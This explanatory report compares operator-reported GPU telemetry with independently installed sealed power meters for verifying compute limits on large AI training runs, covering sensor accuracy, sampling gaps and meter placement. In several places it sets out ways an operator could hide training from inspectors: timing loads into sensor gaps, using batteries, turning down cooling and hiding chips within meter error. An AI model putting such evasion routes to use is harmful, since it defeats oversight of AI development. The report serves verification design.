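# Operator-reported accelerator telemetry and independently installed sealed meters

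## What operators report and what an inspectorate would measure itself

Accelerator telemetry and independently installed meters are two sources of evidence about what the computers in an AI data center have been doing. An accelerator is a chip for the parallel arithmetic of AI, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU). Telemetry is the steady stream of readings that accelerators and their servers produce about themselves, such as power draw, temperature, clock speed and the share of time the processor is busy. The operator, the organisation that runs the data center and controls its hardware and software, collects telemetry with its own programs. An independent meter measures from outside the chip. It belongs to an inspectorate, a body that checks compliance and does not depend on the operator. The inspectorate's staff install, calibrate and read the meter, and they keep it in a tamper-indicating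 enclosure, which nobody can open or alter without leaving evidence an inspector can find.

Operator-reported telemetry and independently installed sealed meters both matter to people who want enforceable rules on very large AI training runs. An operator might declare that a hall of 10,000 accelerators spent last month serving users and trained nothing above the legal limit. Training changes a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, while inference runs the finished model to produce output for users. Both use the same basic arithmetic, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives this as the reason they are hard to tell apart at the chip level. A visitor to the hall would see racks, fans and cables in either case, so checking the declaration would depend on what the operator could show or an outsider could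 measure.

### Limits counted in operations

Existing rules set thresholds in floating-point operations, each an addition or multiplication of numbers in the computer's version of scientific notation. The EU AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ such operations, and it requires the provider to notify the European Commission. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier developers, covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. US Executive Order 14110 temporarily required reports to the federal government at the same threshold (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*). In all three cases, the developer supplies the count.

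NVIDIA's A100, an accelerator from 2020, peaks at 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so 10,000 of them running flat out for thirty days perform about 8 × 10²⁴ operations. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) say in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that training runs commonly reach around half of peak. At that rate the hall needs about 74 days to reach the European limit and two years to reach the Californian one; newer chips would get there sooner. This hall could not break either limit in a single month, even at peak, and an inspector who checks one month learns little about a run that lasts three months or spans several halls. Scher and Thiergart expect that violators of a ban would spread a run over sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each.

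The unit is also ambiguous. During training, accelerators often recompute intermediate results instead of storing them. In Scher and Thiergart's example, a run that theoretically needs 10²⁵ operations performs 1.5 × 10²⁵ on the hardware. Baker and colleagues call the first count model operations and the second hardware operations. A developer can calculate model operations from the model's design and its data. A power meter responds to hardware operations, since repeated operations also use energy.

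Companies also report their own energy use. In April 2026 the US Energy Information Administration was expanding a pilot toward its first mandatory national survey of data-center energy use, according to TechRepublic's *US Moves Toward Mandatory Data Center Energy Reporting as EIA Pilot Expands* (2026). On 27 November it proposed an annual survey of sites of 1 megawatt or more. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) puts the number of filers at 1,400. The utility's meter on the grid connection already provides an outside reading, but that reading is poor evidence of what a building computes. A steady 10-megawatt load resembles those of an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify AI agreements. Inspectors would also need the utility's cooperation, and a determined actor can generate its own power.

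### From a current to a conclusion

Power is still a natural thing to measure, because accelerators in a training run work in step. *Monitoring Oscillations from Large Data Centers* (Jenkins, 2026), a post for the US Department of Energy, contrasts the fairly constant demand of ordinary data centers with that of AI training centers, where thousands of chips run in tightly coordinated cycles. Whether the operator or the inspectorate takes the reading, it goes through the same steps before an inspector draws a conclusion from it.

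| Link | Operator's telemetry | Independent meter |
|---|---|---|
| Physical quantity | Current and voltage on the accelerator's board; activity inside the chip | Current, or current and voltage, at a chosen measurement point: grid connection, rack or one chip's power cable |
| Sensor | Part of the board, from the chip's or server's maker | The inspectorate's own instrument |
| Processing | Firmware on the accelerator | Electronics inside the sealed enclosure |
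| Transmission | Driver software, then the operator's network | A link with data authentication, or an inspector's visit |
| Record | Logs on the operator's servers | The inspectorate's storage |
| Conclusion | An inspector's judgement on files from the operator | An inspector's judgement on the inspectorate's data and the operator's declaration |

Telemetry from an NVIDIA chip usually comes through the NVIDIA Management Library (NVML), the software interface through which programs read a GPU's power, utilization and other values. The accuracy of those values is a separate question. Kimpson and colleagues point out that even accurate readings would come from silicon that the operator controls. An inspectorate could rely on them only with a tamper-resistant way to read them and with attestation of the monitoring firmware, a signed statement by the chip about its identity and the firmware it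 runs. Kimpson and colleagues write that neither exists yet. For a sealed meter, data authentication means cryptographic proof that the data came from a given sensor at a given time and has not been altered.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this kind of metering in a laboratory. He clamped a Rogowski coil, a loop that detects changes in the current through the cable it encircles, around the auxiliary supply of one NVIDIA H200 GPU. A digitizer took about 200,000 samples a second. Software split the trace into five-second windows, reduced each to 25 features and scored how far it departed from earlier recordings of the work the operator had declared. The monitor raised an alarm if three of five consecutive windows departed too far. Kimpson assumes that the operator controls everything that runs on the GPU but cannot touch the coil. The coil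 doesn't detect steady current and the setup doesn't measure voltage, so it can't measure power. The check also relies on recordings from the operator's own chip, so an operator who secretly runs training during the recording session can keep the monitor from detecting it later, without tampering with the coil.

The further a meter is from the chip, the more of the operator's equipment sits between them. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models a meter for a whole facility, with power supplies, distribution gear and possibly energy storage between it and the accelerators. The model assumes that this equipment passes the power through unchanged, but an operator with a large battery might use it to alter the power draw that the meter records.

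Then comes the step from power to computation, where trouble remains even if nobody has touched the data. Kimpson and colleagues write the power at any moment as

P = r F + P₀

where F is the number of operations per second, r the energy each one costs, and P₀ the overhead, such as idle draw and cooling. The meter gives P alone. The operator can change r through the number format, the voltage, the place in memory where the data sit and even the values it multiplies, so a little expensive arithmetic and a lot of cheap arithmetic can draw identical power. Their measure of the damage is β, the largest hidden computation consistent with the power trace, as a fraction of what the machine could have done in that time in the declared number format. On A100s they found β = 1.16 in the worst case. A value above one is possible because the hidden work can run in a faster format than the declared work.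 That is a deliberately cautious bound, but a schedule that matched the energy of honest work still hid at least 0.41. Their calculation assumes a perfect meter that nobody can forge, so a better instrument would not bring these figures down. More information about the work would.

The sections that follow take up the links of this chain: who could change the data there, and how would an inspector notice?

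### The nuclear precedent

For decades, states have reported their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and inspectors have checked the reports with their own measurements. In 2009 the IAEA made 1,983 inspections at 518 facilities. Its *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011) describes how inspectors count fuel assemblies and containers, weigh or scan some of them, and compare the results with the declared figures and the operator's records. Inspectors detect missing items by counting, missing fractions of items with radiation instruments accurate to a few per cent, and small diversions over a long period with laboratory analysis, typically accurate to better than 1%. Cameras, and seals that show whether anyone has opened a closure, help confirm that material keeps to its expected routes and reaches the correct measurement points. The IAEA requires authentication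 of data from unattended instruments, and it shares some equipment with operators under special rules. An inspector who doubts last month's uranium figure can often weigh the uranium again, but a finished computation leaves no comparable material to measure, so checking it requires either a meter in place while the work runs or repeating part of the work.

### What the main proposals ask for

The two most detailed proposals include both operator reports and an inspectorate's own measurements. A RAND working paper by Baker and colleagues, which has not been formally peer reviewed, examines how even rival states could check compliance with rules on AI work that uses thousands of high-end accelerators for months. It describes six largely independent layers of evidence. One comes from inside the chips. Two use devices separate from the chips, with analog sensors such as power meters in one layer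 and taps on the data connections between chips in the other. The remaining three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

Unlike today's telemetry, the layer inside the chips would have accelerators sign certificates of the code and data they had run, which an inspector could trust without trusting the operator's software. Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough for this, and they warn that a hardware flaw could mean replacing millions of them. Ordinary performance counters have a smaller role in the scheme, as one way to count operations when the inspectorate reruns pieces of a declared workload.

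Separate meters are there for bookkeeping, which Baker and colleagues call compute accounting. The inspectorate estimates how much work the accelerators did in total and checks that verified, declared work explains nearly all of it. In the simplest version, a meter on the unit that distributes power to each server reveals how many hours the accelerators were active, and the declared operations convert into hours as follows:

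accelerator-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilization)

Ten thousand A100s active for thirty days make 7.2 million accelerator-hours. Suppose the operator declares 2 × 10²⁴ operations of inference and the inspector assumes that the chips reached 50% of peak. The declaration then accounts for about 3.6 million hours, leaving half unexplained. Hidden training would produce that gap, but so would honest inefficiency. If the chips ran at 25% of peak, the declaration would account for nearly every hour. The result therefore depends heavily on the assumed utilization, and Baker and colleagues put real utilization anywhere from below 1% to around 90%. They suggest that inspectors assume a level operators can reach in practice and offer technical help to those who fall short.

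They sketch two other versions. In one, the inspector estimates operations directly from power and the chip's energy efficiency, so the estimate is subject to the uncertainty about r. In the other, the inspector counts only the hours in which the power pattern matches the one expected from a verified workload. Finer measurement reduces the error but costs more. A few standard electricity meters may be enough for a whole site, while precise readings for single chips may require new server designs with an extra component between each accelerator and its power supply.

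Scher and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), consider how to verify a narrower claim, that known accelerators are not taking part in a large training run. They want operators to keep a registry of what their chips do, detailed enough that a data center trusted by all parties could rerun samples of the recorded work. They rate the registry as feasible within a year and the reruns as one to five years off. They think the registry would benefit from telemetry in which individual chips report their activities. Sensors outside the chips would provide a second check by measuring power draw and traffic between servers. Their list of external measures also includes core utilization, which a clamp on a cable can't measure directly, so in practice it would probably come from telemetry too.

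Scher and Thiergart are sceptical about classifying work from such readings alone. An operator might make training 20% slower so that it resembles inference, and a state could accept the delay. They propose giving an inspector temporary access to the code to confirm that the chips are running approved work and record its power signature. Afterwards the inspector watches only for departures from that signature. Kimpson, whose coil experiment tests this idea, found no earlier empirical study of it that used signals from outside the chip. Scher and Thiergart also favour restricting the bandwidth between groups of, say, 128 accelerators, so that each group can serve text but cannot exchange training updates fast enough to join a large run.

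Neither proposal relies on a power reading alone, and the figures from Kimpson and colleagues support that caution. When the declared work is rerun at an observed operating point, under the tightest of their other restrictions, β falls to 0.059. If that result carried over from their test chips to the hall of 10,000, an operator could still hide about 5 × 10²³ operations a month, enough to reach the European limit in about 21 months.

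As of 4 December 2026, there is no sign in news coverage or preprints that any inspectorate has installed a meter in an AI data center. This is weak evidence that none has, since a confidential trial would leave no public trace. Site visits could begin sooner if inspectors have the legal right to enter. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of verification methods, rates them as deployable now but notes that they cannot provide continuous monitoring. The survey also repeats an earlier judgement by Brundage and colleagues that the highest grade of AI audit, which would include continuous monitoring, is "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". The closest thing to an installed meter is Kimpson's coil, which has produced 23.4 hours of recordings from a single GPU at a research host.

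## How GPU and server telemetry is produced and how accurate it is

### From a resistor to a log file

The power readings in an operator's log start as a voltage on the accelerator's circuit board. The supply current flows through shunt resistors, which have very low resistance, and the voltage across each one is proportional to the current. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-Time Power Measurements*, took several NVIDIA GPUs apart to find this circuit. On an RTX 2060 Super, a gaming card, each resistor is 5 milliohms, so a current of 10 amperes, which is 120 watts at 12 volts, produces 0.05 volts. A current-monitor chip measures this voltage, and a microcontroller on the same board processes the readings.

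A power reading can be no more accurate than the resistor it is based on. If the true resistance is 3% above the nominal value, every reading from that path is 3% too high. Overclockers short the resistors so that the card's reading is too low and it runs past its power limit. Some old or cheap cards have no measuring circuit and estimate power from how busy the parts of the chip are.

The readings then pass to the driver, the software that lets the server's operating system control the GPU. NVML takes them from the driver and makes them available to other programs, including nvidia-smi, NVIDIA's command-line tool. At some point in this process, the readings are averaged over a short window. NVIDIA does not publish how, so Yang and colleagues had to infer the method from the outside.

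The last step is the operator's logging system. Omnia's *DCGM Metrics*, a documentation page for a toolkit that sets up computing clusters, describes a typical arrangement in which a collector on each server reads the GPU driver every ten seconds by default and sends the values to a database. Logging can lose more information than the sensor does. If each power value is the mean over one second, a log that stores one value every ten seconds covers a tenth of the time.

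An energy counter avoids that loss because the difference between two readings is the energy the GPU used between them, however far apart they are. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) used NVML's energy counter as its main measure for a similar reason, since one-second power averages could not resolve short bursts of work. For an inspector who wants a month's total from telemetry, the energy counter is a better source than the power log.

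### What the common counters record

In its current manual for nvidia-smi, NVIDIA defines most of the quantities that operators log.

| Counter | What it records | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Draw of the whole GPU board in watts, as a mean over the last second or as the latest reading | The options available depend on the chip and the driver |
| Energy | A running total in millijoules | Only differences between readings matter |
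| Temperature | Degrees Celsius at the chip's core | Some products give only the margin below the operating limit |
| Clocks | Current frequency of the processing units and the memory, in megahertz | Each reading is a snapshot |
| Memory used | Amount of on-board memory in use | Where the operating system manages this memory, it can look occupied after a program has ended |
| PCIe traffic | Megabytes per second between the GPU and its server over the last 20 milliseconds | Some systems carry most of this data on another link |
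| GPU utilization | Share of time in which at least one program was running on the GPU | Does not measure how much arithmetic the program did |

Some values in the output are not measurements. The reported fan speed, for example, is the device's target speed, and it stays the same even if something blocks the fan.

Servers also have a baseboard management controller, a separate small computer for monitoring the hardware and managing it remotely. Kocher, Wassermann and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks*, recommend it as a source of whole-server power where there is no external meter. They put its usual rate at one reading every five minutes, which is enough for a steady load but too slow to follow a one-second training step. Its readings cover processors, memory and fans as well as GPUs, and they don't go through NVML, but both sets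 of records still belong to the operator.

### Why "GPU utilization" is a poor guide to arithmetic

NVIDIA defines GPU utilization as the percentage of a sample period, between a sixth of a second and one second long, during which one or more kernels (programs that run on the GPU) were executing. A kernel counts whether it keeps the whole chip busy or leaves most of it idle, so a hall that logs 95% utilization may be doing much less than 95% of the arithmetic it could.

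NVIDIA GPUs divide their processing units into blocks called streaming multiprocessors, and an A100 has 108 of these blocks. A kernel that ran continuously on a single block would produce a GPU utilization of 100%, while the average activity of the blocks would be just under 1%. GPU utilization also counts all the time a kernel spends waiting for data from memory.

Enskat and Wiesner (2026), in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation*, measured the gap in almost 3,000 short training runs on six GPU models. They compared GPU utilization with model FLOPs utilization (MFU), the arithmetic that a model needs in theory for the text it processes, divided by the chip's peak:

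MFU = (tokens per second × operations per token) ÷ peak operations per second

When the NVIDIA chips processed one text sequence at a time, reported utilization was 40 to 55%, while model FLOPs utilization (MFU) was about 1%. At 128 sequences, reported utilization was near 90% and MFU was between 28 and 44%. On AMD's MI210, utilization was reported as 100% at every setting because AMD's software takes it from a counter that works as an on/off flag.

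GPU utilization is still somewhat informative, since on most of the NVIDIA cards it tracked reported power about as well as MFU did, or better. But when Kocher and colleagues spread training over four H100s, they found almost no correlation between power and utilization (−0.03).

### Counters that come closer

Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM) is NVIDIA's set of libraries and tools for observing and managing data-center accelerators. Besides the ordinary counters, it reads hardware counters inside the chip. NVIDIA's *Profiling*, the documentation page for this feature, defines several that say more about the work done:

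- Streaming-multiprocessor activity is the fraction of time in which a block had at least one group of threads assigned, averaged over all blocks. Threads that are waiting for memory count as active.
- Tensor activity is the fraction of cycles in which the tensor cores, the units that multiply matrices, were active.
- FP64, FP32 and FP16 activity do the same for the ordinary arithmetic units in 64-, 32- and 16-bit formats.
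- Memory-bandwidth utilization is the fraction of cycles in which data moved to or from the GPU's own memory. In practice it peaks at about 80%.

The Kempner Institute, which publishes its own GPU monitor, uses multiprocessor activity as its main measure of real GPU use. For large AI models, tensor activity is probably the better guide to how many operations a GPU performs, because most of their arithmetic is matrix multiplication.

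Tensor activity is a fraction of clock cycles, so it doesn't show how many cycles the chip runs per second. In NVIDIA's example, a test load on an A100 reaches about 253 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or 81% of the chip's peak of 312 trillion, while tensor activity reads 93%. A clock below its maximum could account for the difference. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) therefore combines tensor activity with clock frequency to estimate useful work. On an H100 repeating one matrix multiplication, the clock varied between about 1,201 and 1,558 megahertz as the chip managed its power and heat. At the same tensor activity, the higher frequency means 30% more arithmetic per second.

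DCGM averages tensor activity over the collection period but records clock speed at a single moment, so the fleet-scale estimate has a little sampling noise. With a reading every 30 seconds for 50 minutes, the 95% confidence interval was within 0.22 percentage points of an estimate of about 55%.

An inspector checking a legal threshold can't rely on this estimate alone, for two reasons. Tensor activity combines floating-point and integer matrix instructions, and the number of operations per instruction depends on the number format, so the inspector also needs to know the format. The counter, like a power meter, responds to hardware operations rather than model operations.

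DCGM logs will have gaps, too. DCGM collects these counters once a second by default and ten times a second at most. Some chips can't read all the counters at once, so DCGM alternates between groups and estimates each from samples. Very frequent collection can then return zeros. NVIDIA's developer tools need the same hardware, so NVIDIA tells users in its guide to pause DCGM while they run one. During the pause, the log fills with blanks for every GPU on that server. An hour of blanks gives an inspector a reason to ask what happened, but it isn't by itself evidence of hidden work.

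### The 2023 tests

For years, NVIDIA's documentation gave the accuracy of the power reading as plus or minus 5 watts. Yang and colleagues tested the timing of the readings on more than 70 GPUs from 12 generations, but they could check the accuracy against an external meter only on the 20 or so GPUs to which they had physical access.

The researchers' meter sat between the power supply and the card and recorded 5,000 samples a second. It also measured the power the card drew through its server slot, except for the slot's 3.3-volt line, which can carry up to 10 watts. The test program switched the GPU between high and low load in a square wave with adjustable height and timing.

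Under constant load, reported power was almost perfectly linear in metered power, but the slope was not one. The error grew in proportion to the load and in most cases stayed within about 5%. A 5% error equals the documented 5 watts at a load of 100 watts, but reaches 35 watts at the 700 watts an H100 can draw.

Yang and colleagues attribute this error to the resistors, whose makers specify tolerances in percent. That is plausible, and the errors showed no pattern by model or manufacturer. But their meter also had tolerances, of 0.1 volts and 0.5 amperes. Together these could cause an error of about 7 watts at a load of 150 watts, or nearly 5%, and a little over 2% at 420 watts. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from the meter, particularly at low power.

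For a hall of 10,000 accelerators, whether the chips' errors are independent matters more than how large the error is on one chip. Independent errors largely cancel. If each chip's reading were off by a random 3% or so, the total would be off by about 0.03%. An error that all the chips share, say from one batch of resistors, would not cancel. Yang and colleagues say only that the errors could average out, with no guarantee.

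Timing tests showed that the power reading on an A100 updates every 100 milliseconds, but each value is an average over only 25 of them. Nothing the chip does in the other 75 milliseconds affects the reading.

| Chip and reading | New value every | Period each value covers |
|---|---|---|
| V100 | 20 ms | 10 ms |
| A100 | 100 ms | 25 ms |
| H100, "instant" | 100 ms | 25 ms |
| H100, default | 100 ms | the last 1,000 ms |
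| GH200, GPU part | 100 ms | 20 ms |

Yang and colleagues' claim in their abstract that an H100 samples only a quarter of its runtime thus applies to the "instant" option. It is less clear how the default option works. They describe the average on NVIDIA chips generally as a running average of the instant reading. If the H100 builds its one-second average from 25-millisecond samples, that average also leaves out the time between samples.

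To see how much a gap can matter, take an H100 whose load repeats every 100 milliseconds, in step with the sensor. Suppose it draws 700 watts in the quarter that the sensor samples and 200 watts in the rest. The instant reading is a steady 700 watts, and the true mean is

0.25 × 700 + 0.75 × 200 = 325 watts.

With the levels reversed, the reading is 200 watts and the true mean is 575 watts. The same program could produce either error, because the user can't control the sensor's cycle, which starts when the machine boots.

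Most real workloads don't stay in step like that. If a training step takes 130 milliseconds, the window falls on a different part of each step, and over minutes the average approaches the true one. Yang and colleagues used this to correct the problem. On the A100, repeated loads of 100 milliseconds gave energy errors with a standard deviation of up to 30%. Once they inserted a few pauses of 25 milliseconds to shift the load against the window, it fell below 5%. (An operator could, of course, also time a load to sit in the gaps.)

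The researchers then ran nine ordinary programs, including image and language models, on an RTX 3090 and an A100. When they ran each program once and accepted the reported power, their energy figures were off by 39% on average. Repeating the program, varying its timing and discarding the first readings cut the error to 4.9%, about what the resistor error alone would explain. Correcting for the slope and offset they had measured on each card could remove nearly all of the rest. Using its own meter, an inspectorate could in principle calibrate each GPU once and then get good long-run energy figures from the chip's sensor, as long as nobody tampered with anything after the calibration.

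### What holds for newer chips and drivers

The 2023 results describe software that NVIDIA keeps changing. Even within that year, the averaging window for the standard power reading changed on most GPUs of the A100's generation other than the A100 itself. The reading was a one-second average in drivers from before March 2023, a 100-millisecond average in version 530, and a one-second average again in later versions. A power log is therefore hard to interpret without the driver version.

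The accuracy claim has changed as well. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites NVIDIA documentation for an error of 5%, which agrees with the 2023 tests. The power section of the current nvidia-smi manual has no accuracy figure. The manual still limits the one-second average to GPUs of the A100's generation and newer, "except GA100", which is the chip in the A100 itself.

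*PowerSensor3* (Van der Vlugt, Oostrum and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source meter that takes 20,000 samples a second and compares it with the built-in sensors on two newer workstation cards. On an NVIDIA RTX 4000 Ada, the sensor's instant reading agreed reasonably well with the meter but missed the short dips between phases of a two-second program. The researchers judged the sensor's one-second average completely inadequate for measuring the energy of a program that short. On an AMD W7700, the built-in readings matched the meter closely. Neither card is a data-center chip, so these results show more about what vendors' sensors can do than about the accelerators in a large training run.

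Kocher and colleagues tested a data-center server with four H100s, though most of their runs used only one. They connected a calibrated laboratory meter to the server's power supplies and trained small image models, recording the GPU's energy for each epoch (one pass through the training data). Per-epoch energy measured by calling nvidia-smi ten times a second had a correlation of only 0.64 with the meter, compared with 0.99 when they read the same sensor directly through NVML. The nvidia-smi method had dropped samples. In 39% of epochs it returned ten readings or fewer, although an average epoch lasted 11.8 seconds and should have produced about 118. Over a whole training run, both methods reached a correlation of 0.99.

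That is encouraging for long-run totals, but a correlation of 0.99 does not show that a sensor is accurate. One that always read 10% low would correlate perfectly. The absolute figures from this experiment are harder to use because the meter measured the whole server. To isolate the GPU, Kocher and colleagues subtracted the processor and memory readings and a further 811 watts for the parts that no internal sensor covers. In their calibration runs, those parts drew 783 watts when the server was idle and 941 under a stress test, a difference as large as the draw of a lightly loaded GPU in their runs. In a typical run, nvidia-smi's total was 8.3 watt-hours (12%) below the meter-derived figure of about 67. If the other parts drew more than 811 watts during training, some of that shortfall comes from the subtraction.

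NVIDIA's GH200 puts a processor and a GPU in one package. Yang and colleagues found that its "instant" GPU power reading rose with activity on either part, so it covered the whole package. They also saw jumps of more than 100 watts in the separate processor-side power sensors, which they couldn't explain. NVIDIA's manual now lists module power under its own heading for the H100's generation and later, which may have cleared up the confusion about what the GPU reading covers.

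*Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* (2026) tests whether the machine's readings agree with one another on AMD's MI250X and MI300 accelerators, by comparing power derived from the energy counters with the sensors' power readings. There appears to be no published test of the on-board sensors in NVIDIA's H200 or its Blackwell generation against an external power meter, though vendors and large operators may well have run such tests privately.

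Researchers work around the sensors' limits. *Kareus* (2026), a system for saving energy in model training, repeats each piece of work for five seconds because NVML's sampling interval of about 100 milliseconds makes shorter measurements unreliable. It also lets the GPU cool for five seconds between tests, since a hot chip draws a different amount of power for the same work. For that reason alone, an inspector should expect some difference between a reading taken at a cold start and one taken hours into a run of the same program.

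### How a power error becomes an error in operations

A 5% error in power does not mean a 5% error in computation. In the equation from Kimpson and colleagues, P = rF + P₀, the overhead P₀ doesn't depend on how much arithmetic the chip does. Solving for the operations per second gives F = (P − P₀) ÷ r, and a small relative error in P grows by the factor

P ÷ (P − P₀).

Enskat and Wiesner's runs suggest how large this factor can be. Chips processing one sequence at a time did almost no arithmetic but drew around 60% of the power they drew when processing 128 at once. If that 60% is treated as overhead, the factor is 1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5, though this is a crude estimate because the 60% includes memory traffic. A 5% error in power then becomes a 12.5% error in estimated operations.

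The error cancels if the inspector calibrates on the same chip. If the sensor reads 5% high, the values of r and P₀ found with it are also 5% too high. The error does not cancel if r and P₀ come from a different chip or a laboratory meter. For the 2023 type of error, a record of one accelerator over time is therefore more trustworthy than a comparison between accelerators.

### What the chip can report and a clamp cannot

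A meter on a power cable records one or two quantities. Telemetry from the same GPU includes the amount of memory in use, traffic to its server and to other GPUs, clock speeds, temperature and tensor core activity. It also includes the board's serial number, which matches the number printed on the hardware, so an inspector can tie a log to a physical board. When NVIDIA's accounting mode is on, the driver keeps statistics for each program that ran, though new entries eventually overwrite the oldest. Combining several of these quantities may help distinguish training from inference when power alone does not.

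This telemetry is already available for every chip in the hall. The sensors come with the board, NVML comes with the driver, and any user on the server can query power without special rights. Reading DCGM's hardware counters requires an administrator, but collecting them slows the work very little. The parts for a PowerSensor3 cost less than €100 per card, and fitting one means opening the server and rerouting the card's power through the sensors. For 10,000 accelerators, the parts would cost up to €1 million, excluding labour.

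## What separate power meters record, from the grid connection to the chip

An inspectorate can avoid opening every server by measuring the same electricity further up the supply, where one meter covers thousands of chips. The reading then includes whatever else draws power on that part of the supply, and some of the site's electricity may bypass the meter.

### How a meter works

Electrical power is voltage times current. An electricity meter samples both many times a second, multiplies each pair of samples and averages the products. Adding up the power over time gives energy. The meter has to sample voltage and current at the same instant because both alternate, completing 50 or 60 cycles a second, and they don't always peak together. When they don't, the product of their average sizes is higher than the true power. The power factor is the true power divided by that product. At a power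 factor of 0.95, a connection that appears to carry 100 MW carries 95 MW. An inspector whose instrument senses only current therefore has to assume a voltage and a power factor.

Current is harder to measure than voltage. A shunt, like the ones on accelerator boards, works with alternating and direct current, but installing it means interrupting the circuit, and it gives off heat in proportion to the square of the current. One of the 5-milliohm resistors on the RTX 2060 Super would give off 5 kW of heat at 1,000 amperes, so shunts for large currents have far lower resistance.

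A current transformer is a coil on an iron ring that surrounds the cable. The alternating current in the cable induces a much smaller current in the coil, for example 5 amperes for every 2,000, which the meter reads. A Rogowski coil, the sensor in Kimpson's experiment, has no iron. It detects changes in the cable's current, and electronics add these up to recover the current. The coil is a flexible loop that a technician can close around a live cable, which makes it attractive for existing buildings.

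Both kinds of coil work from the grid connection down to the server's power supplies, which convert alternating current to direct current. Neither responds to steady current, so measuring power past that point requires a shunt or a sensor that responds to a constant magnetic field.

### What "accurate to 0.2%" means

Utilities bill large customers with revenue meters, which standards sort into accuracy classes. The class number is the largest permitted error, as a percentage of the reading, under stated conditions. Under IEC 62053-22, a class 0.2S meter must stay within 0.2% when the current is at least 5% of its rated value and in step with the voltage. Between 1% and 5% of rated current, the limit is 0.4%. The current transformers that supply the meter have their own accuracy class, so a 0.2% meter behind 0.2% transformers could be off by 0.4% if the errors add.

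On a 100 MW site, a 0.2% error is 200 kW, the power of about 285 chips at 700 watts each. Suppose an operator hid that many chips inside the error, and each performed 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the peak of an NVIDIA H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. In a year they would perform 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just short of the European threshold. Ten such sites working together would pass it in under four months, even at 35% of peak.

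The instrument in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* has random noise, an averaging window and a calibration gain, which multiplies every reading. The noise matters less the longer an inspector watches. The gain error doesn't shrink, since a meter that reads 0.2% low in January will probably read about 0.2% low in June. The inspector can trust a change between two months more than the level in either, but comparing months won't reveal chips that were there from the first day.

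A meter's averaging window determines which load patterns its readings show. If each reading is the mean over one second, a load that rises and falls exactly once a second looks flat. Billing data often come in 15-minute blocks, which hide any variation within a block. This lost detail doesn't matter for a monthly energy total.

### Five places to put a meter

Measuring closer to the chip takes many more instruments, from a few standard meters per site to the one inserted device per chip that Baker and colleagues envisage. The table uses the earlier hall of 10,000 accelerators and assumes eight accelerators per server, four servers per rack and two power feeds per rack.

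| Measurement point | What the reading includes besides the accelerators | Meters needed |
|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | Cooling, lighting, conversion losses and every other hall on the site | A few for the whole site |
| Hall | Processors, fans, network and storage in the hall, and sometimes its cooling | Perhaps a dozen, one for each main panel |
| Rack | The rack's processors, memory, fans, switches and power supplies | About 630 |
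| Server | One server's processors, memory, fans, drives and power supplies | At least 1,250 |
| Chip | Memory and voltage regulators on the accelerator's own board | 10,000 |

**Grid connection.** Cooling is the hardest part of the reading to account for because it depends on the weather. If a 100 MW site uses 15 MW for cooling, a hot week that raises cooling power by a tenth adds 1.5 MW, more than seven times the meter's permitted error. Kimpson and colleagues advise against subtracting a fixed allowance for such overhead because the operator controls the fans, clock speeds and idle states. An operator could turn down the cooling and use the saved power for hidden work.

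A meter on the panels that supply one hall excludes the other buildings and often the chillers, which tend to have their own circuits. If the hall draws 12.5 MW, a 0.2% error is 25 kW, about the power draw of 36 chips. The reading combines every job in the hall, so it can't show that 1,000 accelerators in one corner were doing something different from the rest.

**Rack.** Operators already measure power at the rack for their own purposes. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes a cluster where a chip in each rack's power supply samples voltage and current and calculates power. The engineers compared these readings with those from an oscilloscope connected to the rack's input and from sensors on upstream power panels. The power supplies systematically overestimated the rack's true draw, and the engineers adopted a statistical correction.

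Rack meters that read too high can help an operator hide an undeclared load. Suppose an inspectorate compares its own meter on the hall with the sum of the operator's rack readings. If those readings are 3% too high, the two totals will match even when an undeclared load is drawing 3% as much power as the racks.

*Green500* (2026) describes the power metering behind a ten-rack cluster's entries in the Green500, a ranking of supercomputers by the arithmetic they do per watt. For the 2024 entry, the power-distribution units in the racks sampled 4,000 times a second and gave one power value per rack each second. For the 2025 entry, the team measured the energy of the entire system at 5,000 samples a second and continued the rack readings for comparison.

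The ranking's rules grade a measurement by how finely it divides the machine, how much of the machine and which subsystems it covers, and the instrument's sampling rate, accuracy and location. An inspectorate would have to settle the same details in advance, or two measurements of the same hall could differ even if both were taken honestly. The inspectorate would also need its own way of collecting the data, because in the 2024 arrangement the values traveled over an ordinary management network into a database, where an operator could change them.

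**Server.** *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) broke down the power drawn by a server with two Blackwell GPUs, each configurable up to 600 watts, and two processors rated at 330 watts each. It subtracted the GPU, processor and memory readings from the server's total, and the remainder covered items such as fans, conversion losses, drives and the management controller. All of these figures came from sensors inside the server. A meter on the server's power cords would record only the total, so an inspector who wanted the GPUs' share would have to take the other readings from the operator's telemetry or estimate them. The processors account for 35% of the combined rating of processors and GPUs in this server, but a smaller share in a training server with eight accelerators.

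Some newer racks have no separate power cord for each server. Shared power supplies convert the current for the whole rack and deliver it through a common direct-current bar, so a clamp-on current transformer cannot measure current beyond the rack's input.

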